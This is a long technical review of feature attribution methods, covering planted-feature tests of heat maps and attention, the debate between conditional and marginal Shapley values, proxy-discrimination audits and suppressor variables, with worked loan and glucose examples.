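A model won't necessarily use a planted feature that predicts the label perfectly, because the original features may predict the label just as well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) found this problem in an earlier test, which was based on the assumption that a model trained on pictures of dogs and birds must rely on the planted backgrounds. But the model could achieve high accuracy from the animal alone or the background alone.

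Zhou and colleagues made the original features less useful for prediction by keeping each image's label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. The original features could then predict the new labels with an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. They then added a visible change, such as a watermark, that depended on the new label. With r = 0.5, the original image doesn't help predict the new label, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be using the planted feature. A model can also use the absence of a watermark, so they counted importance as correctly placed if it fell anywhere a watermark could have appeared.

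Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with five kinds of planted change: watermarks, blurring, noise, and shifts in brightness or hue. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all the importance should have fallen on the changed region, but none of five popular attribution methods consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image. Its success depended heavily on the kind of change, and it worked better on more visible watermarks, which people are more likely to notice anyway.

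The team also tested attention weights, the numbers that some language models use to combine information from different words. Researchers sometimes treat these weights as measures of importance. The team randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using these words. These words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, so someone looking at the weights would hardly have noticed them.

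Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better on the same reviews, finding nearly all the relevant words. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, the models sometimes also selected articles from the other half. These words were no use to the classifier, but a reader would naturally assume they contributed to its prediction.

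Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on a model with a planted feature before using it on the model of interest. If the method fails, that is a good reason to distrust it, but passing is weaker evidence that it works, because a method that finds a planted watermark may still miss a feature that is harder to see.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also tested whether methods raise false alarms. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays or dog pictures from one class. To check whether a model used the planted feature, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They classified the model as relying on the feature if more than 85% of these images moved to the feature's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for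 every class and every planted feature.

An ideal heat map for a model that relied on the tag would highlight only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely real maps resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. For models that relied on the tag, average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across four methods and three tasks. For normal models shown the same tagged images, they ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog pictures, simple gradient maps scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model relied on it. With the blurred background, the maps showed the reliance poorly, if at all.

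In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. When the model relied on a planted feature, participants who had received no warning about such features gave a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had received a warning, the median fell to 2 with TCAV, a method that measures a model's reliance on concepts chosen by the user, and stayed at 3 with the other two. TCAV can reveal that a model relies on a hospital tag only if the user thinks to test for one.

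### Planted features in 2025 and 2026

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attributions reflect what a model has learned or merely what stands out in an image. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

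Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area high importance for all three kinds of network. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for at most 3%. The heat maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including a well-known case in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses.

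Some of this importance may still reflect how the model behaves. The AUC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. But a highlighted watermark does not show that the network learned to associate it with dogs. The same doubt applies to the heat maps of the chest X-rays, which is why swapping the markers gives much stronger evidence than the maps do.

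Other recent tests vary the strength of the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes training separate models with a coloured block on between 0% and 100% of the training images, using a different colour for each class. As the models rely more on the block, their accuracy on clean images falls, and a good method should give less importance to the real content. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. The researchers put a patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in training, then put the same patch on pictures of ships. The larger the share, the more the method concentrated on the patch. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a colour cast among its planted shortcuts. This is a harder test for heat maps because a tint over the whole image has no location to highlight.

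In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to have particular preferences. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as flats, and assigned each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models learned from 5,000 example choices, which did not include the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices, estimated from these the weights the models used, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

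The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights in use for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the weights were random, a model could not reach these correlations by giving the reasons most people would give. Reports from the original models, which lacked the planted preferences, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside those examples. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had, but accuracy there is weaker evidence that a model has access to its own reasons, because it can be right just by having common preferences.

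## Whether Shapley values should credit a feature the model ignores

An attribution method that works as designed can still credit a feature the model ignores. For example, when a lender's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, one of SHAP's two versions gives all the credit to the postcode, while the other gives nearly half to income, which the model ignores.

### Dividing a prediction among features

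SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the rise in earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible joining orders. In SHAP, the members are the model's features, and the amount to divide is the model's prediction for one input minus its average prediction.

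Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two numbers.

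A model needs a value for every feature, so calculating v(S) requires a way to fill in the features outside S. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values fill them in from inputs that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values fill them in from all the data, regardless of the known values: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

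Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional version. That version is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation for correlated features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that SHAP should be defined with the marginal version.

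### Two features that always agree

Their example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂.

With conditional filling, the expected output is ½ when neither feature is known. Knowing x₁ gives the output directly. Knowing only x₂ also gives it, because x₂ reveals x₁. So x₂ adds x₁ − ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and its Shapley value is

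φ₂ = ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(0) = x₁/2 − ¼

The Shapley value of the ignored feature is ¼ when both features are 1 and −¼ when both are 0, so it is never zero. The Shapley value of x₁, the feature the model returns, is the same, so the two features share the credit equally.

Marginal filling draws x₁ from the whole dataset even when x₂ is known, so x₁ still averages ½. So x₂ contributes nothing, whether it is added before or after x₁. Its Shapley value is 0, and x₁ receives the full x₁ − ½.

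### The refused applicant

In the loan case, the two features agree for 95% of applicants. If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the model's average output is 0.5. We can then look at one of the 475 applicants who have both a listed postcode and a low income.

| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Low income | 0.95 | 0.50 |
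| Listed postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only for income, where conditional filling gives P(refused | low income) and marginal filling gives P(refused | do(low income)), the two shares from the start of the report.

| Feature | Conditional Shapley value | Marginal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.275 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
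| Income | ½(0.95 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.225 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |

For one of the 25 refused applicants with higher incomes, the conditional values are 0.725 for postcode and −0.225 for income. A reader would take the negative value to mean that the applicant's income had helped the application, although the model does not use income.

If the model refused people by income instead, the conditional values for the applicant with both traits would swap, to 0.275 for income and 0.225 for postcode. The feature the model uses still gets the larger value, but only by 0.05, and this gap shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the conditional values are the same whichever feature the model returns. More generally, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that any two models that agree on all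 the data receive identical conditional values. Conditional values therefore can't identify which of two perfectly correlated features a model uses, for the same reason that accuracy and fidelity can't.

### The case for marginal values

A common argument for marginal values appeals to the Dummy axiom. Chen and colleagues, following Sundararajan and Najmi, state that this axiom requires a feature to receive zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal values satisfy the axiom, but conditional values violate it whenever an unused feature carries information about a used one.

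Shapley's original theory has a similar axiom that applies to v rather than to the model, under which a member who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Conditional values satisfy this axiom because income adds 0.45 to v when it comes first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also states the axiom in this form. Shapley's theorem shows that, if one accepts his axioms, there is only one fair way to divide a given v, but it can't show which v to divide.

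Janzing and colleagues therefore rely on a causal argument. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number on the form. In the town, income may affect where people live. Inside the lender's computer, the entries on the form are the causes of the output, and changing one entry leaves the others as they were. The effect of setting some entries to fixed values is then exactly the marginal expectation:

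E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This requires only that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program, so it doesn't depend on knowing what causes what in the town.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds an argument against the conditional version. If postcode determined income, postcode would get credit for everything it reveals about income, and the values would be 0.5 for postcode and 0 for income. If income determined postcode, income would get 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and postcode the remaining 0.05. The conditional values, 0.275 for postcode and 0.225 for income, are the averages of these two results. Rozenfeld proves that this holds for any model with two features and concludes that the conditional approach introduces spurious causal effects, in both directions at once, wherever features are correlated.

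Even a weak correlation is enough for conditional Shapley values to credit a feature the model ignores. Suppose a linear model has two standardised features with correlation ρ and uses only one of them, with coefficient β. Rozenfeld's formula gives the unused feature a conditional Shapley value of ρβ/2 times the feature's value. With a correlation of 0.2, that is a tenth of β for each standard deviation from the mean.

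Rozenfeld's claim that the conditional approach is "fundamentally flawed" depends on reading the values as causal effects. The figure of 0.225 is correct as a measure of how much an applicant's income reveals about the decision, which involves no causal claim. But the lender would be wrong to cite it in a letter as the reason for the refusal.

### The case against marginal values

Marginal filling combines values from different people, which can produce impossible combinations, such as Rozenfeld's example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. Frye and colleagues show that combining pixels from two images of handwritten digits can produce an image that resembles no digit. The lender's rule works the same way on any form, but a neural network can give erratic outputs on inputs unlike its training data, and marginal Shapley values average those outputs into the explanation. Rozenfeld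 accepts the problem but considers it a practical one, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

Frye and colleagues measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two kinds perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features received the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations failed this test in about a quarter of cases with the least noise and two-thirds with the most, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal explanations failed because they combined features from different points, which created new outliers.

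The researchers determined the correct answer in that test from how they had made the data. The detector could be perfectly accurate without using the first five features in the way they expected, so some of the errors counted against the marginal version may correctly describe what the detector responded to. But histograms of the detector's outputs support the researchers' diagnosis, because they show that it scored mixed inputs that should have looked normal very differently from real normal points.

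Frye and colleagues' other objection concerns sensitive traits. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but the marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. Frye and colleagues explain that this can happen because, if the other features determine a person's sex, one can replace every use of sex in the model with a calculation from those features without changing the prediction for any real person.

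They describe this as hiding the model's dependence on sex. The marginal value is correct under this report's definition of faithfulness, because the network no longer responds to the entry for sex. But the value can't show that the network treats men and women alike, because the predictions are almost the same as before.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more serious failure, in which a developer can build a model whose output depends only on race for every realistic applicant but behaves differently on unrealistic combinations of features. Marginal values rely heavily on those combinations, so they can give race no credit. An auditor would then have a false account of every decision about a real person. The paper proposes, as a compromise, restricting the marginal approach to inputs near the data.

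### Three experiments on real data

Chen and colleagues tested both versions and argued that each suits some purposes. They first trained a linear model on the records of 25,535 people in NHANES, an American health survey, to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input. Its marginal value was zero for everyone, but its conditional values were not, because BMI is correlated with features such as waist circumference.

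Including BMI in the explanation also reduced the relative importance of the four features in the model, so conditional values depend on which unused columns the analyst includes. If the lender's file lists income twice, once by the year and once by the month, the conditional values for the refused applicant become 0.20 for postcode and 0.15 for each income column. Income now has a total of 0.30, more than postcode, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

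The second experiment considered applicants who want to know how to get a loan. Using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, the team trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting from the top, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more when the features were ranked by marginal Shapley values.

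That result was close to inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is how much the score changes when the mean replaces the feature's value. The experiment also only changed entries on a form, whereas an applicant who really cut the loan amount would usually change the monthly repayment too. Still, it shows the problem with the conditional version, which would lead some applicants to change features the model doesn't use.

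In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues used Shapley values to learn about the world. They started with measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by average Shapley value, once with the conditional version and once with the marginal version. Down to each position, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

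The lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, some of which may be true causes. Marginal Shapley values give the dropped genes no credit. Conditional Shapley values share credit across the group, so the true causes in it rank higher, but so do genes that are only correlated with them.

Marginal values found more of the 40 genes with an elastic net, a regression method that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, than with the lasso. The researchers judged switching to the elastic net about as effective as using conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

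### Whether the choice depends on the use

Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that marginal values suit questions about the model and conditional values questions about the data. The claim about marginal values is convincing, because conditional values can't be used to tell features that affect the decision from features that don't.

The second half needs more qualification, because conditional values still divide up the model's output. In the lender's town, low income causes default and the address has no effect, yet the conditional values of the lender's model give the postcode the larger share. Conditional values describe the outcome well only if the model predicts it well. According to Frye and colleagues, as a model approaches the true probabilities, v(S) approaches P(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given the known features. To check this, they trained a random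 forest on survey data to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those drugs and measured how much each drug improved accuracy. The improvements closely matched the conditional values of the first forest.

Conditional values aren't causal, even when the model is perfect. A perfect model of default in the lender's town would give the applicant with both traits a 20% chance of default, 7.5 percentage points above the average of 12.5%. Given only the postcode, the expected risk is 19.25%. The conditional values are therefore 4.125 points for income and 3.375 for postcode, so postcode gets 45% of the credit for a risk it doesn't affect. The marginal values are 7.5 points for income and 0 for postcode.

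Sharing credit among correlated features may be acceptable to a biologist, because a laboratory can then test the genes at the top of the list, and including a few that do nothing does less harm than missing a cause. A charity that can afford only one programme can't test its candidates first. Sharing credit therefore helps when drawing up a list of candidates but misleads when choosing what to act on.

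### Crediting an unused feature to reveal discrimination

Another reason to credit a feature outside the model is to detect proxy discrimination. A lender might delete race from its form but keep postcodes that reveal it. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could expose this by giving importance to race, just as they gave importance to BMI, but they add that a simple analysis of correlations could also identify the proxies.

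Marginal Shapley values can miss a disparity between groups. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unfairness in software, reports a SHAP importance of only 0.010 for race in a network trained on the Adult census data. But the network's demographic parity ratio was 0.564, where 1 would mean that different groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate. The paper attributes the difference to features correlated with race.

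It doesn't follow that race should get credit for the predictions. Suppose income were the legally protected trait in the loan case. Its conditional value of 0.225 is half the difference between the 95% refusal rate for people with low incomes and the overall rate of 50%. Anyone who can calculate this value already has each applicant's income, and could instead report that the model refuses 95% of one group and 5% of the other. Those figures are easier to understand and less likely to be mistaken for a claim about which features the model uses.

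A conditional value of zero does not guarantee equal treatment either. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives an example in which a feature x₁ is equally often −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a protected trait equals x₁². The model's score is a linear function of x₁ alone. Both versions of the Shapley value give the trait a value of zero, because the average score is the same in both groups. But if the score is x₁ itself, a lender that refused everyone scoring above 1.5 would refuse half of one group and nobody in the other. The conditional value does reflect this difference if it is calculated for the refusals instead of the scores.

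Crediting race would also not show which feature carries the information, which a lender needs to know to fix the model. Raskutti and colleagues treat this as a separate question from demographic parity. Under their test, a feature is not a proxy if it adds no information about the protected trait once all the other features are known. The test would miss two identical proxies, since neither adds information once the other is known.

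*Beyond Demographic Parity* takes a more useful approach by crediting only the features the model receives, then checking whether the credits reveal a person's group. In the loan case, the marginal value of postcode is 0.5 for everyone refused and −0.5 for everyone accepted, so one can guess an applicant's income group from it with 95% accuracy. The paper tested the approach on simulated data where one feature was correlated with the protected trait but irrelevant to the target the model learned. The check's accuracy correctly stayed near chance, while checks based on the inputs themselves gave a false positive. On American income data, the approach identified education as a strong proxy for race. It finds the disparity and the feature responsible without crediting anything the model ignores.

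Any such audit covers only the model the auditor examined. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if a proxy and an innocent feature are correlated and about equally useful, an audit that ranks them by SHAP in a single model will flag the proxy about half the time, depending on the random seed used in training. In one simulation, they trained 20 models on two features with a correlation of 0.9. When the features had equal effects on the outcome, the ranking reversed in about 50% of comparisons between models. With effects of 1.05 and 0.95, it reversed in 34% or 48%, depending on the SHAP setting. With effects of 1.10 and 0.90, it never reversed.

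The proof is compatible with SHAP describing each model correctly, because two training runs can produce models that rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This is sensible for judging a lender's training procedure, but a refused applicant faces only one model, and the average doesn't explain that model's decision.

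### The dispute in 2026

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values is "not a settled matter", and treats them as estimates of two different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the same position. It says that marginal values show how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a reference value, while conditional values show how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. The survey advises researchers to state which version they used. "SHAP values" could mean either, and the two can differ considerably when features are correlated. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, the variant for models built from decision trees, use marginal values by default. Analysts may also prefer marginal values, since the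 analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found a marginal variant the clearest.

Computing conditional values requires estimating how the features depend on each other, usually without any indication of the error. Gnasso also addresses this weakness by deriving confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance over a whole dataset. In simulations with 500 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. However, the features in these simulations were independent, which is the easiest case.

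Other researchers reject both versions and build on a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a feature X₁ that affects the output both directly and through a second feature, X₂. Marginal values miss the indirect effect because they draw X₂ at random even when X₁ is known. Conditional values include it, but they also use X₂ to infer X₁ and give X₂ credit for the result, although X₂ has no effect on X₁. The researchers call this mistake causal reversal. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of the graph instead of to whole features.

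This changes what the Dummy axiom requires. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, a feature must receive zero if it has no causal influence on the outcome, either directly or through other features. If low income leads people to live in the listed postcodes, income may receive credit for a refusal even though the model ignores it. With Rozenfeld's values for that causal direction, it would get 0.45 of the 0.5. That credit partly reflects how people in the town come to live where they do, as well as what the model calculates. It also depends on the graph, since income would get nothing if the arrow were reversed.

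In *Explainability in machine learning*, a Bank of England staff blog post that gives their own views, Cickovic and Serafino doubt that either alternative is practical. Conditional values require an estimate of how all the features vary together, and causal ones require a graph that few projects have. The two also ran simulations to show how correlation affects the usual methods, using datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the rankings with the true weights. The rankings matched the true order almost perfectly when the features were independent. When the typical correlation between two features was about 0.20, the median rank correlation with the true order fell, mostly to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some of the 500 runs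 had a negative rank correlation.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but they judged the methods against the weights that generated the data. A fitted model may rely on different features, as the lender's does, and a method that correctly identified those features would score badly. The results are good evidence against reading SHAP rankings as facts about the world. To test whether the rankings were true of the models, they would have had to compare them with the fitted models, which would have been easy for the linear regression because its coefficients can be read directly.

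One proposal is to sort correlated features into groups and explain predictions by group. If the groups are independent of each other, the two versions of Shapley values then agree. Treated as a single feature, income and postcode receive 0.5 for the refused applicant, whether the missing values come from similar applicants or from everyone. The applicant would learn that the decision depended on income, postcode or both, but not which of them to change.

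## Features a model needs although they are unrelated to the outcome

If a model relies on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, an accurate explanation of the model can look wrong when someone checks it against the data.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has already eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, the reading is

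G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and what they ate that morning has nothing to do with whether they have it. But breakfast changes what the reading means. With these numbers, a reading of 125 indicates a 96% chance of diabetes after a light breakfast (C = 20) and a chance below one in 10,000 after a heavy one (C = 100). A good model therefore uses C, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

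C is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. Raskutti and colleagues would call it marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant.

### Two small examples

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe two cases simple enough to solve by hand. In the first, the outcome Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

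X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise, independent of Y but correlated with each other. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses a version in which both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

Because of that correlation, X₂ carries information about the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ is 0.8X₂, so the best model subtracts it:

X₁ − 0.8X₂ = Y + (H₁ − 0.8H₂)

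The remaining noise has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. Guessing Y from X₂ alone is right 50% of the time, compared with 84% for the sign of X₁ alone and 95% for the sign of X₁ − 0.8X₂.

Haufe and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which doesn't change any decision. Dividing 1 and −0.8 by √(1 + 0.8²) gives weights of about 0.78 and −0.62. X₂ has the same distribution whatever the value of Y, but anyone who read these weights as measures of importance would think that X₂ mattered nearly as much as X₁ and that a high X₂ was evidence against Y = 1.

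In the second case, Y and X₂ are independent and X₁ = Y − X₂. The two features sum to Y, so the best model gives both a weight of 1. If X₂ is also −1 or 1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely combinations of Y and X₂.

| Y | X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | Output, X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

X₁ alone determines Y when X₁ is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0, so a model without X₂ would be right 75% of the time, while a model with both features is always right. The output is independent of X₂, because it is equally often 1 and −1 for each value of X₂, even though the model adds the full value of X₂.

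Brain researchers have been familiar with this problem since 2014, when Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues published *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, but a large weight in a linear model may mark a place where the sensor picks up only noise, which the model subtracts from other signals.

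### Why attribution methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what a range of attribution methods give in the first case. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 1, their formulas produce these values:

| Method | Credit for X₁ | Credit for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, or gradient of the output | 0.78 | −0.62 |
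| Marginal Shapley value | 0.78X₁ | −0.62X₂ |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Rise in squared error when the values are shuffled | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | Above zero | 0 |

The first four methods change or remove one feature while keeping the other fixed. The output changes with X₂ when X₁ is fixed, so these methods credit X₂. LIME also credits X₂ because it fits a linear model to the output, which is already linear here. A counterfactual explanation shows the user the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and here that change involves both features.

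Conditional Shapley values take the correlation into account but still credit X₂. Learning X₂ first doesn't change the expected output, because the output is independent of X₂. Learning X₂ after X₁ does change the expected output, and the Shapley value averages the two changes.

Deletion tests, which remove a feature and measure how much performance drops, also favour explanations that credit the suppressor. Without X₂, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 84%. Shuffling X₂ lowers it further, to 78%, because the model then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in X₁. The test therefore rates an attribution that credits X₂ as faithful. That rating is correct if faithfulness means describing the model accurately, but it doesn't show whether X₂ is related to Y.

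Pattern, the last method in the table, gives X₂ zero because the covariance of X₂ with X₁ − 0.8X₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. M-plots and FIRM, which Wilming and colleagues also studied, give zero too. Both start from the average output at each observed value of a feature, and that average is the same for every value of X₂.

Looking only at the highest-scoring features isn't a safe remedy, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, as Wilming and colleagues point out. With the same correlation but three times as much noise in X₁ as in X₂, it would be 2.4 times as large. Units account for part of this, since X₂ never has the larger weight per standard deviation in this example. But with more features, a suppressor can outrank an informative feature even on a common scale.

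### Benchmarks with known answers

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built a test from images of 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that differed between two classes appeared in the upper and lower left. A distractor, whose strength varied at random, appeared in the upper left and upper right. The best model would use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left, but nothing in the right half was related to the class. Wilming and colleagues counted any importance that an explanation assigned there as an error.

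They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. They then used AUC to measure how well each method ranked class-related pixels above unrelated ones. LIME and two shuffling methods stayed around 0.6, SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Some methods gave the upper right of the image, which contained only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left, which contained only the signal.

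Pattern had an advantage in this test because the researchers defined the right answer as the pixels associated with the class, and Pattern measures each pixel's covariance with the output of a model that predicts the class. The results are good evidence that the other methods don't find such pixels reliably, but they don't show that those methods misdescribe the classifiers.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to problems that linear models can't solve. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on 64-by-64-pixel images and tested sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model. In one task, the shapes moved and rotated. In another, the class depended on whether the two shapes had the same sign, meaning both were brighter or both were darker than the background. The background was independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes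 neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use the background beside a shape to estimate and remove the noise behind it.

The attributions were usually less accurate with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as the researchers had predicted. But with smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on both of these tasks. An edge detector ignores the model, so a high score on this benchmark isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful. The method may only be finding sharp outlines, which stand out against a smooth background.

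### Removing the suppressor from an explanation

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, which adapts Pattern to non-linear models. PatternLocal first approximates the model near one input with a linear formula, as LIME does. It then takes real data near that input and measures how each feature varies with the formula's output. A feature that doesn't vary with that output gets no credit, even if it has a large weight in the formula.

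Their example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor, d, all independent. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the distractor from both signals. For an input with s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 0.5, the gradient is 2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −1 for x₃, so x₃ seems as important as x₂. But the sum of the features weighted by these gradients, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, equals 2s₁ + s₂, which does not depend on d, so PatternLocal gives x₃ zero importance.

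This calculation uses the correlations in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so PatternLocal would return roughly the original weights. Users therefore have to choose between a neighbourhood narrow enough to describe one decision and one wide enough to reveal the suppressor.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the moving shapes and on the task with paired signs, except that edge detectors did as well or better on moving shapes with smoothed noise. The edge detectors failed in the examples Gjølbye and colleagues show from a second test, which used brain scans with artificial lesions. The team tuned every method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known answers. This made the comparison fair, but nobody could tune a method that way on a real problem, where the answers are unknown. Gjølbye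 and colleagues also report physiologically plausible explanations for a set of brain recordings, but plausibility is weaker evidence than a match with known answers.

### Telling suppression from confounding

A suppressor and a shortcut can look identical in a heat map but call for opposite responses. Clark and colleagues explain the difference with their watermarked pictures of cats and dogs. Under confounding, the watermark might come from a photographer who mostly takes pictures of dogs, and a model that uses it may fail when the photographer's habits change. Under suppression, the watermark is equally common in pictures of both animals but partly covers them, so the best model would detect it in order to subtract it from the picture.

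Unlike the networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, those trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal had the same AUC, 0.89, on all three kinds of test set, including the one without watermarks. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate.

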